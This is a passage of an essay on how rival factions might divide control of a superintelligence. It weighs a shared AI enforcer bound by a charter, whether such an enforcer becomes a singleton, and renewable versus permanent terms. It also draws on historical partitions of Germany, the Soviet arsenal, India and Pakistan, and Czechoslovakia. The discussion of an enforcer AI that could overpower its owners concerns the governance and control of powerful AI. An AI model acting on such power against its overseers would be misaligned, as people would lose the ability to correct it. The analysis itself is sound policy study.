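The main objection to an enforcer is that it brings back the original problem. A, B and C divided their superintelligence because they couldn't agree on its orders, and now they own another one together. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, describe how control could return indirectly in a project whose AI follows a written constitution. If the project's board decides whatever the constitution leaves unclear, and may also change the text, the board has ultimate control over the AI.

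A defender of the enforcer can reply that it would need very few orders. The joint system constantly needed instructions on rockets, medicines and forests, whereas the enforcer could follow a short, fixed charter. It would keep each faction's machines out of the others' territory, inspect large computing sites and collect its share of new hardware. A and C can agree on a border even if they value forests differently.

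*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* makes a similar argument about the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The agency has had some success because it keeps to nuclear matters. The essay argues that the agency would lose credibility if activists used it to promote gay rights in Iran. It also concedes that powerful countries can ignore the agency, so the example helps explain why weak states put up with a narrow enforcer but doesn't show that such an enforcer can control strong ones.

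The history recounted in the essay suggests that narrow mandates may expand. The American constitution lists the powers of the federal government, and the essay criticizes Franklin Roosevelt for using the Great Depression as a pretext to go far beyond them. An obedient AI might follow its mandate more faithfully than a politician would, but the mandate would then have to cover situations its drafters never imagined.

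Suppose the charter forbids factions from entering or damaging each other's territory, and requires the enforcer to stop violations with as little force as possible. Fifteen years later, faction A invents a beam for cutting up asteroids. The border no longer protects faction C, because A could fire the beam from its own territory and destroy all of C's data centres within a second, before the enforcer could react. A has broken no rule and insists that it only wants ore.

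The enforcer could take the charter literally and do nothing unless A fired. C would then survive only as long as A allowed it to, and A could demand C's land without using the beam. If the enforcer instead followed the charter's purpose, it could confiscate the beam. A would lose a valuable tool, and the enforcer would gain the power to ban any invention it considered too dangerous. The enforcer could also give beams to B and C so that all three could deter each other, but then each would have a reason to fire first.

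Asking the factions might not help, because A has enough votes to block a ban on its own invention, as with the list of forbidden requests under quotas. A deadlock would therefore be as good for A as a victory. The drafters could reverse this by banning every new technology until all three factions approved it, but C could then hold up A's whole space industry to get concessions. Requiring three keys to amend the charter would stop A from rewriting it, but wouldn't settle what the charter means.

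The drafters could also give the enforcer a rule for such gaps, and tell it to do whatever all three would have agreed to at the start, before they knew who would invent what. Let g be what an unrestricted beam is worth to its inventor and L what it costs each of the others. If each faction's chance of being the inventor is proportional to its hardware, they would have expected

A: 0.5g − 0.5L

B: 0.3g − 0.7L

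C: 0.2g − 0.8L

All three would have banned the beam if L was greater than g and allowed it if L was less than a quarter of g. Since the beam threatens everything C owns, a ban seems right. But if L was half of g, A would have allowed the beam and B and C would have banned it, so the rule gives no answer. The enforcer would also have to estimate g and L, and A would surely dispute the estimates.

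A charter greatly reduces how often the factions have to agree, but some of the rare decisions that remain could determine whether a faction survives. The factions would be wise to choose a judge, or at least a method of choosing one, before any of them knows whom the first hard case will favour.

### Several powers or one

It is unclear whether a superintelligence divided under a common enforcer is still divided. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton can be a dictatorship or a democracy, and can contain many independent groups with different goals. One example is a superintelligence that people hardly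 notice, because it acts only as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions".

An enforcer that guarded the borders, taxed new hardware and could defeat all three factions together would be a singleton by this definition. A, B and C could live very differently, but one power would be above them. An enforcer with only 38% of the hardware would not be a singleton. It could still protect C from the other two with C's help, but the three factions together could overthrow it, which would give them a last resort if it went wrong.

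The case is less clear if the charter is completely fixed, because an enforcer that only applied its rules would hardly be making decisions. That would change when A built its beam and somebody had to decide what the rules meant.

Systems that follow a treaty could in principle form a singleton without a fourth system. Bostrom counts a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself as a singleton if it is detailed enough to coordinate what the whole world does. A short treaty about borders would probably not qualify, because it would leave A, B and C free to pursue unrelated goals.

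The difference matters because a singleton can prevent arms races and a wasteful race to colonise space, but if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. Among several independent powers, a badly run state may lose people to its neighbours, copy their successes or fall to a stronger rival. Under a common enforcer, citizens of C could still move to B, and C could learn from B's medicine, so much of the protection against a bad commander would remain. But the enforcer adds the risk of a mistake in the charter, which would apply everywhere, so neither moving nor learning from a neighbour would help.

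Distance could eventually turn one enforcer into several. Suppose the factions settled different galaxies and sent a copy of the enforcer with every ship. If the copy in Andromeda sent a question about the charter back to the Milky Way, it would wait about 5 million years for the answer. It would have to interpret the charter itself, and over time the copies might apply the same text differently.

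### Renewable and permanent terms

If nobody can write a charter for every future case, the factions might prefer one that expires. MacAskill and Hadshar want the first AGI project to have an explicitly temporary form of government, because people will be able to design a better one later, with more time and the help of advanced AI. They would also fix each country's voting power, because a country that could create digital citizens at will might otherwise outvote all the others. But fixed votes could eventually become very unfair to countries whose populations had grown, which is another reason to reconsider them.

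*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) never expires, but its main members can amend it at any time if they all agree. Since 1991, thirty years after it took effect, any of them has been able to call a review conference. A majority at the conference can propose changes, but every main member must ratify them. If the changes haven't taken effect within two years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. A dissatisfied member can therefore leave, but only slowly and with warning to the others.

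As 1991 approached, the foreword to a study by Frank Klotz warned that the Antarctic Treaty might face major revision or even elimination, and urged a review of American interests in Antarctica. But no member asked for a conference. In 1991 the members instead signed an environmental protocol that bans mining. ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty* (2024) explains that the protocol does not expire either, although any main member can call for a review after 2048. The Lowy Institute counts the treaty among the most enduring achievements of international law since the Second World War.

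A, B and C could borrow the treaty's rule on territorial claims. Nothing a country does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support a claim to land there, so members have less reason to build bases just to strengthen their position in later talks. Under a similar clause, factories built during one term would give their owner no right to a larger share in the next. This would remove A's legal argument for a larger share, but A would still have the factories.

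The treaty is much weaker evidence about enforcers, because it has none. Members can inspect each other's stations at any time, but a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if everyone involved consents. These arrangements have been enough in a place where no country could gain power over the others by breaking the rules.

With superintelligences, the most important clause may be the one covering what happens if a term ends without a new agreement. Moorhouse's two-party model illustrates how much depends on it. Suppose the two sides split 10,000 units equally under an enforcer that switches itself off at the end of the term. By then, one side will have a 92% chance of winning a contest for everything, but neither knows in advance which side it will be. For each arrangement, the table shows the guaranteed amount that each side would consider equally good at the start of the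 term.

| Arrangement | Value to each side at the start |
|---|---|
| Permanent even split | 5,000 |
| Renewal, with both sides sharing the surplus equally | About 4,390 |
| Renewal, with the stronger side dictating the terms | About 145 |
| No agreement at all | 100 |

With renewal, each side loses only about 12% of the value of the permanent deal if the later talks are fair. But if the stronger side can dictate the new terms, renewal destroys nearly all the insurance that the original deal provided.

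The factions could avoid this by keeping the enforcer and the old terms in place until all of them agreed on new ones. In the model, neither side could then lose by negotiating, since either could refuse and keep its 5,000 units. But a bad rule would survive as long as one faction benefited from it. If the enforcer had read the charter literally and let A keep its beam, A could refuse every change C proposed.

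## What partitions among states have shown

Governments have divided countries, treasuries and armies, though no one has yet divided a superintelligence. After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, four governments had to decide who would keep its nuclear weapons. Political scientists have also compared civil wars that ended in partition with those that didn't. A, B and C can draw on this history for some evidence on whether rivals fight less once each has its own territory and government.

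### The case for separating enemies

In *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars*, Kaufmann (1996) argued that such wars come to a stable end only when the two sides live apart, each in territory it can defend. During the war, each side arms itself out of fear and so frightens the other, which political scientists call the security dilemma. It is worst where the two populations live in the same towns, because whoever strikes first can drive the other out.

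Kaufmann thought that separating the populations mattered more than making the new territories formally independent, and that a partition which left the populations mixed would not reduce the killing. But forced moves cause great suffering, and *When All Else Fails* (Kaufmann 1998) recommended them only in the most extreme cases, where massive violence is otherwise almost certain.

### Three tests and three results

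Sambanis (2000), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, objected that supporters of partition had relied on a few cases they had picked themselves. He compiled a list of 125 civil wars since 1944, 21 of which led to partition, and checked whether each had ended and not resumed within two years. War returned after 5 of the 21 partitions (24%). Of the other 104 wars, 27 (26%) had resumed or never stopped. Excluding the eight wars still going on when he wrote, war returned in 19 of the remaining 96 (20%).

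Sambanis then controlled for other influences, such as the number of victims and the country's ethnic make-up. Among ethnic wars, he estimated that partition lowered the chance of lasting peace by about 3 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 37 points lower to 30 points higher, so partition could have done a lot of good or a lot of harm.

Chapman and Roeder (2007), in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, reached a result much more favourable to partition. They kept only the 72 wars between 1945 and 2002 that they classed as nationalist, meaning one side claimed a right to its own state. They also separated full partition from looser arrangements that Sambanis had counted with it. They measured success more strictly, counting any renewed violence between the same parties within two years as a failure, even if it fell short of war.

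| Settlement | Violence resumed within two years | Nearest equivalent for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Partition into recognised states | 14% | Partition |
| De facto separation along a ceasefire line | 50% | An exit that the others refuse to recognise |
| One unitary state | 63% | Joint command |
| Regional autonomy inside one state | 67% | Domain division |

Chapman and Roeder attribute the poor record of autonomy to the fact that it gives regional leaders their own institutions, which they can use to build support, while the central government still claims authority over their region. Both sides therefore have something to quarrel about and the means to escalate. After a full partition, they have few joint decisions left to fight over.

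If this carried over to A, B and C, domain division would be more dangerous than either a clean split or no split. But the difference in peace outcomes between autonomy and a unitary state was not statistically significant, and the 14% failure rate for partition comes from just one failure in seven cases. By a standard calculation, that result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 58%.

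In *What's in a Line?* (2009), Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl repeated Chapman and Roeder's analysis, changing one choice at a time. The table gives the estimated effect of partition on peace compared with a unitary state. Zero means no difference, and a positive number means peace was more likely to last.

| Change to the analysis | Estimated effect of partition | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
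| None | 2.43 | Yes |
| Count only a return to civil war as failure | 1.35 | No |
| Keep only the 39 wars that were really about separatism or self-rule | 1.65 | No |
| Date Croatia's partition to 1991 | 1.37 | Barely |

The failure rate of partitions can depend heavily on how researchers date a single case, such as Croatia. Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991 and fought the Yugoslav army until the turn of the year. From 1992 to 1995, its government fought Serbs in the Krajina region who wanted to secede. Chapman and Roeder dated the partition to 1995, after which peace held. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl dated it to 1991, which makes the second war a failure of partition. That change alone raises the failure rate from one in seven to two in seven.

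Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl also ran their own test on 145 civil wars from 1945 to 1999, with up to 22 partitions. They counted a return to war within two years as failure, including wars between the new states and wars that other groups started, because partition can create new enemies, as it did in Krajina. C might have the same trouble if some of its members later wanted to leave with a share of its machines.

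They found no significant effect. With a strict list of 12 partitions, they estimate that partition cuts the odds of peace by more than half, but the 95% interval runs from about a twentieth of the odds without partition to about four times those odds. They also found no benefit when they looked five years ahead or followed each peace until it failed. They call their evidence suggestive and accept that partition may work under some conditions.

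### What the statistics leave out

Two years of peace is a very short test for anyone dividing a superintelligence. India and Pakistan count as a success in Chapman and Roeder's data, and so do Ethiopia and Eritrea, even though they fought a bloody war from 1998 to 2000. A commander who expects to live beside a rival for centuries would want to know how long peace lasted beyond the first two years.

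Partition also more often followed the bloodiest wars, and peacekeepers were present after 71% of the partitions Chapman and Roeder studied but only a third of the settlements that kept a country together. In *Separation or Inclusion?*, Ayres raises the possibility that the balance of military power determines both how violent a conflict becomes and how it ends, in which case violence would not be the real reason for separating the two sides.

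All these studies cover only countries that have had a civil war, and A, B and C have not fought one. Sambanis compares his method to a medical trial that enrols only people who are already ill. The method therefore leaves out peaceful splits such as Czechoslovakia's, which may be more useful examples for partners who are still willing to talk to each other.

Chapman and Roeder partly fill this gap with a wider comparison of new states. Among those founded after 1954 that were at peace when they became independent, ethnic war or genocide later broke out in 5 of 25 states created by partition (20%) and 15 of 67 created in other ways (22%). They also found that states that had once belonged to the same country did not clash significantly more often than other pairs of states, although the estimated risk grew and came close to significance when they looked only at the first 25 years after independence.

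The statistics therefore give A, B and C little reason either to trust partition by itself or to think it makes war more likely. Individual cases can show more about how particular terms worked.

### Germany: a council that needed unanimity

After Germany surrendered in 1945, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union governed it together. Each power's commander ran one zone. Matters that affected the whole country went to the Allied Control Council, where all four commanders had to agree. At Potsdam that summer, the American, British and Soviet leaders promised to treat Germany as a single economy. France, which had not been invited, used its veto to block the central agencies that would have managed transport, finance and trade.

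When a veto blocked the council, each commander could still decide for his own zone, so every deadlock moved power from the council to the zones. In May 1946 the Americans suspended reparations deliveries from their zone, and in January 1947 they and the British merged the economies of their zones. The Soviet commander walked out of the council in March 1948, and in June the western powers introduced a new currency without Soviet consent. By October 1949 Germany had become two states.

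The rule for what happens during a deadlock may therefore matter more to A, B and C than the voting rule. Under their original terms, the system does nothing without a majority, which gives all three a reason to keep negotiating. If each faction could instead use the machines on its own territory until they agreed, the faction happiest working alone would have no reason to compromise.

Berlin lay about 160 kilometres inside the Soviet zone, and the four powers had divided the city too. In 1945 they had agreed in writing on three air corridors to the western sectors, but their arrangements for roads and railways were much looser. When the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors in June 1948, it closed the land routes and canals but left the corridors open. Western aircraft supplied about two million people for almost a year. If C's machines stood on A's land and used A's power lines, C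 would want its access rights in writing, and preferably a second source of power.

The two German states never went to war with each other. But the armies of two opposing nuclear-armed alliances faced each other across the border, so it is hard to know how much of the peace was due to the partition. The two states reunified only in 1990, after the East German government had lost control of its people.

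### The Soviet arsenal: one heir instead of four

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were spread over four republics. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, the third-largest stock in the world. Kazakhstan had about 1,400, Belarus had fewer than 100, and Russia had the rest.

Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine first tried to share command of the Soviet nuclear weapons. Under an agreement they signed in Minsk on 30 December 1991, the Russian president could decide to use the weapons only with the consent of the other three leaders. But the launch codes stayed in Moscow, so the other three states depended largely on Russia to respect their veto. The former Soviet republics gave up their joint military command in 1993.

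In the meantime the former Soviet republics had begun to gather the nuclear warheads in Russia. The United States strongly encouraged this because it did not want several new nuclear powers. All the smaller battlefield weapons had left the other republics by May 1992. That month Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. The last strategic warheads reached Russia in November 1996.

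Ukraine bargained the longest. It couldn't launch the missiles without the codes. Its engineers might eventually have taken control of some missiles, but experts still disagree about how difficult that would have been. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations and other benefits. That December, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it.

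The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. The parties were to consult if someone questioned whether a signatory had kept its promises. They also promised to seek help from the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons.

In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea and backed an armed uprising in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for the promised consultations, and Russia refused to take part. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions but did not send troops to fight. In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion. Seven years before the annexation, Chapman and Roeder had cited the rapid decline in Russian support for claims on Crimea as an example of how partition can weaken old claims.

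Concentrating the Soviet nuclear weapons in Russia avoided the danger of four nuclear powers, three with new and untested controls. But Ukraine gave its warheads to the neighbour it had most reason to fear. Keeping them might not have made Ukraine safer, because Russia could have attacked in the 1990s to stop it from gaining control of the missiles. Russia gave Belarus and Kazakhstan similar security assurances and has attacked neither.

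C would be in Ukraine's position if it left its machines and its copy of the weights with A in return for a promise that nobody had a duty to enforce. The Budapest Memorandum did not solve the commitment problem that arises when one party keeps the weapons. C would do better to ask for something it could keep under its own control, even if that was much less than a fifth of the system.

### India and Pakistan: a formula with gaps

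Britain announced in June 1947 that it would divide India, and the two new states became independent in mid-August. Officials had about ten weeks to divide the property of a country with nearly 400 million people. They agreed that Pakistan would take 17.5% of the financial assets and debts, and they split the army roughly two to one in India's favour.

Applying the formula was harder than agreeing on it. Pakistan's share of the cash was 750 million rupees. It received 200 million at once, but India withheld the other 550 million after fighting broke out in Kashmir, and paid only in January 1948, after Gandhi began a fast. All the weapons and ammunition factories were on Indian territory, and India kept them and agreed to pay compensation. A faction that expects its share in instalments, or expects money in place of machines, also risks having the other side withhold what it owes.

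The border caused far more suffering. Cyril Radcliffe, a British lawyer who had never been to India, had about five weeks to draw it through Punjab and Bengal, where Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs lived in the same towns. The public saw the result two days after independence. Some 15 million people fled across the new border, and estimates of deaths range from 200,000 to two million. The joint force that was supposed to keep order in Punjab lasted about a month.

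Radcliffe had no authority over the princely states, whose rulers could choose which country to join. Kashmir's Hindu ruler, most of whose subjects were Muslim, hadn't chosen when fighters from Pakistan invaded in October 1947. He then joined India, and soon the two halves of the old army were at war. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl count three wars between India and Pakistan after partition and a long insurgency in Kashmir. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. They fought again in 1999 and for four days in May 2025.

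Even some temporary terms caused trouble. The new border cut through Punjab's irrigation canals, and an agreement that kept the water flowing to Pakistan expired on 31 March 1948. India shut off several canals the next day. In 1960, with the World Bank's help, the two countries signed a treaty that gave each the main use of three rivers. It survived several wars before India suspended it in April 2025. The shutoff in 1948 shows why A, B and C might want old terms to continue until they have agreed on new ones. The 1960 treaty suggests that even bitter rivals can keep to a division for decades if it is simple and lets each act alone most of the time.

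### Czechoslovakia: two rules and an old border

After elections in June 1992, the winning parties in the Czech and Slovak halves of Czechoslovakia could not agree on how much power the federal government should have or how fast to reform the economy. Their leaders, Václav Klaus and Vladimír Mečiar, decided to split the country. They held no referendum, although polls suggested that most people in both republics preferred a common state. Parliament approved the split in November, and the country ceased to exist at the end of the year.

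When Czechoslovakia split, its two republics divided most federal property by two rules. Each republic took the land, buildings and other fixed assets on its territory. They split most movable property, including much of the army's equipment, two to one, because the Czech republic had about 10.3 million people and Slovakia 5.3 million. With these rules, they did not have to agree on a price for every barracks and railway station.

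A, B and C could do the same by leaving power stations where they are and dividing chips by quota. Leaving fixed assets in place would be fair only if they were already spread in reasonable proportion. If most of the power stations were on A's land, C would need compensation, and might receive it as slowly as Pakistan did.

The Czech Republic and Slovakia planned to keep a common currency for at least six months after they separated. The currency union lasted less than six weeks because people expected a separate Slovak currency to lose value and moved their money to Czech banks. Arguments over gold and bank debts continued until 2000. Neither problem led to violence, and a customs union lasted until both countries joined the European Union in 2004.

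### Why some splits stayed peaceful

The four cases differ in several ways that might explain how they turned out.

| | Border | Populations | Outside powers | Most dangerous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Lines between zones, with western Berlin surrounded | German on both sides | Troops of opposing alliances on each side | Under the control of the great powers |
| Soviet republics | Existing internal borders, which Russia recognised and later broke | About 25 million ethnic Russians outside Russia | Written assurances to Ukraine, but no duty to defend it | Concentrated in Russia |
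| India and Pakistan | New and hurried, with Kashmir unsettled | Heavily mixed in Punjab and Bengal | Britain was leaving | Army divided; both later built nuclear weapons |
| Czechoslovakia | Existing internal border | About 3% of people in the Czech republic were Slovak, and 1% in Slovakia were Czech | Both hoped to join western institutions | Army divided; no nuclear weapons |

Clear borders seem to help, although Russia invaded Ukraine across a border that was clear and recognised. According to Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl, Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war over unsettled parts of their border even though their populations had separated completely. A, B and C would therefore need to settle who gets every valuable asset before they part, including assets that seem unimportant at the time.

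Mixed populations made the division of India far bloodier than Czechoslovakia's. Dividing a superintelligence is easier in this respect, because moving machines out of a rival's territory doesn't make anyone homeless. If the factions are countries, though, a new border will still leave some people in a rival's territory. They may also depend on services that the other side's system provides.

The evidence for outside guarantors is stronger. Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* found that in civil wars between 1940 and 1990, peace talks always succeeded if a third party agreed to enforce the terms and usually failed if none did. This may be partly because outsiders prefer to guarantee agreements that are likely to work. A guarantor need not be neutral. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl attribute part of the peace in Cyprus since 1974 to Turkey's superior army, which protects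 one side. Three nuclear powers signed security assurances for Ukraine, but none promised to fight for it.

The cases don't settle whether sharing or concentrating the most dangerous assets is safer. India and Pakistan each began with part of a professional army and were using it against each other within months. Czechs and Slovaks also divided an army and never fought. Concentrating the Soviet nuclear weapons in Russia prevented a contest among four nuclear powers but left Ukraine with no nuclear deterrent of its own when Russia attacked. Concentration would look better if A, B and C had a strong enforcer. Without one, C would probably be right to insist on its own share.

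Goodwill may explain Czechoslovakia's peaceful split better than any of these terms do. Klaus and Mečiar both preferred separation to the compromises on offer, and neither wanted the other's territory. Partners with that much goodwill can split peacefully, but they might also have stayed at peace without splitting. A's interest in C's wilderness is therefore a worse sign for peace than the deadlock over the budget.

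### How superintelligences differ from states

States divided most of their assets on the assumption that what one side received, the other no longer had. When a train carried a warhead from Ukraine to Russia, Ukraine had one fewer, and inspectors could check. The 1991 solution of transferring warheads would work for chips but hardly for software, because a faction can secretly keep a copy of the model's weights. Copying also means that no faction would have to go without the model, whereas Pakistan had to go without weapons factories after the partition of India.

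States also change slowly. If one country's economy grows 3 percentage points faster than its neighbour's, it takes more than 20 years to double its relative size. India's army has been larger than Pakistan's since 1947, and both sides have had time to adapt, make alliances and build new weapons. The balance between superintelligences could shift much faster, so a peace that lasted decades between states might last a much shorter time between A, B and C.

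New states also join a world of existing states, where they can find allies and trading partners, and where large neighbours may punish an aggressor. Fearon (2004), in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order*, compares the norm against changing borders by force to an arms control agreement. He also warns that case-by-case partitions can damage this order. If major powers support a partition only once violence reaches a certain level, other groups that want a state have a reason to reach that level too. A, B and C could make the same mistake by letting a faction leave only after a serious breakdown, since anyone who wanted to leave would then have a reason to cause one.

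Rival commanders of superintelligences could not count on a wider group of states to help if one of them attacked another. American and British air forces supplied West Berlin during the Soviet blockade, and Ukraine has received weapons and money from dozens of countries. If three commanders, A, B and C, controlled the only superintelligences in the world and A attacked C, only B would be strong enough to help.
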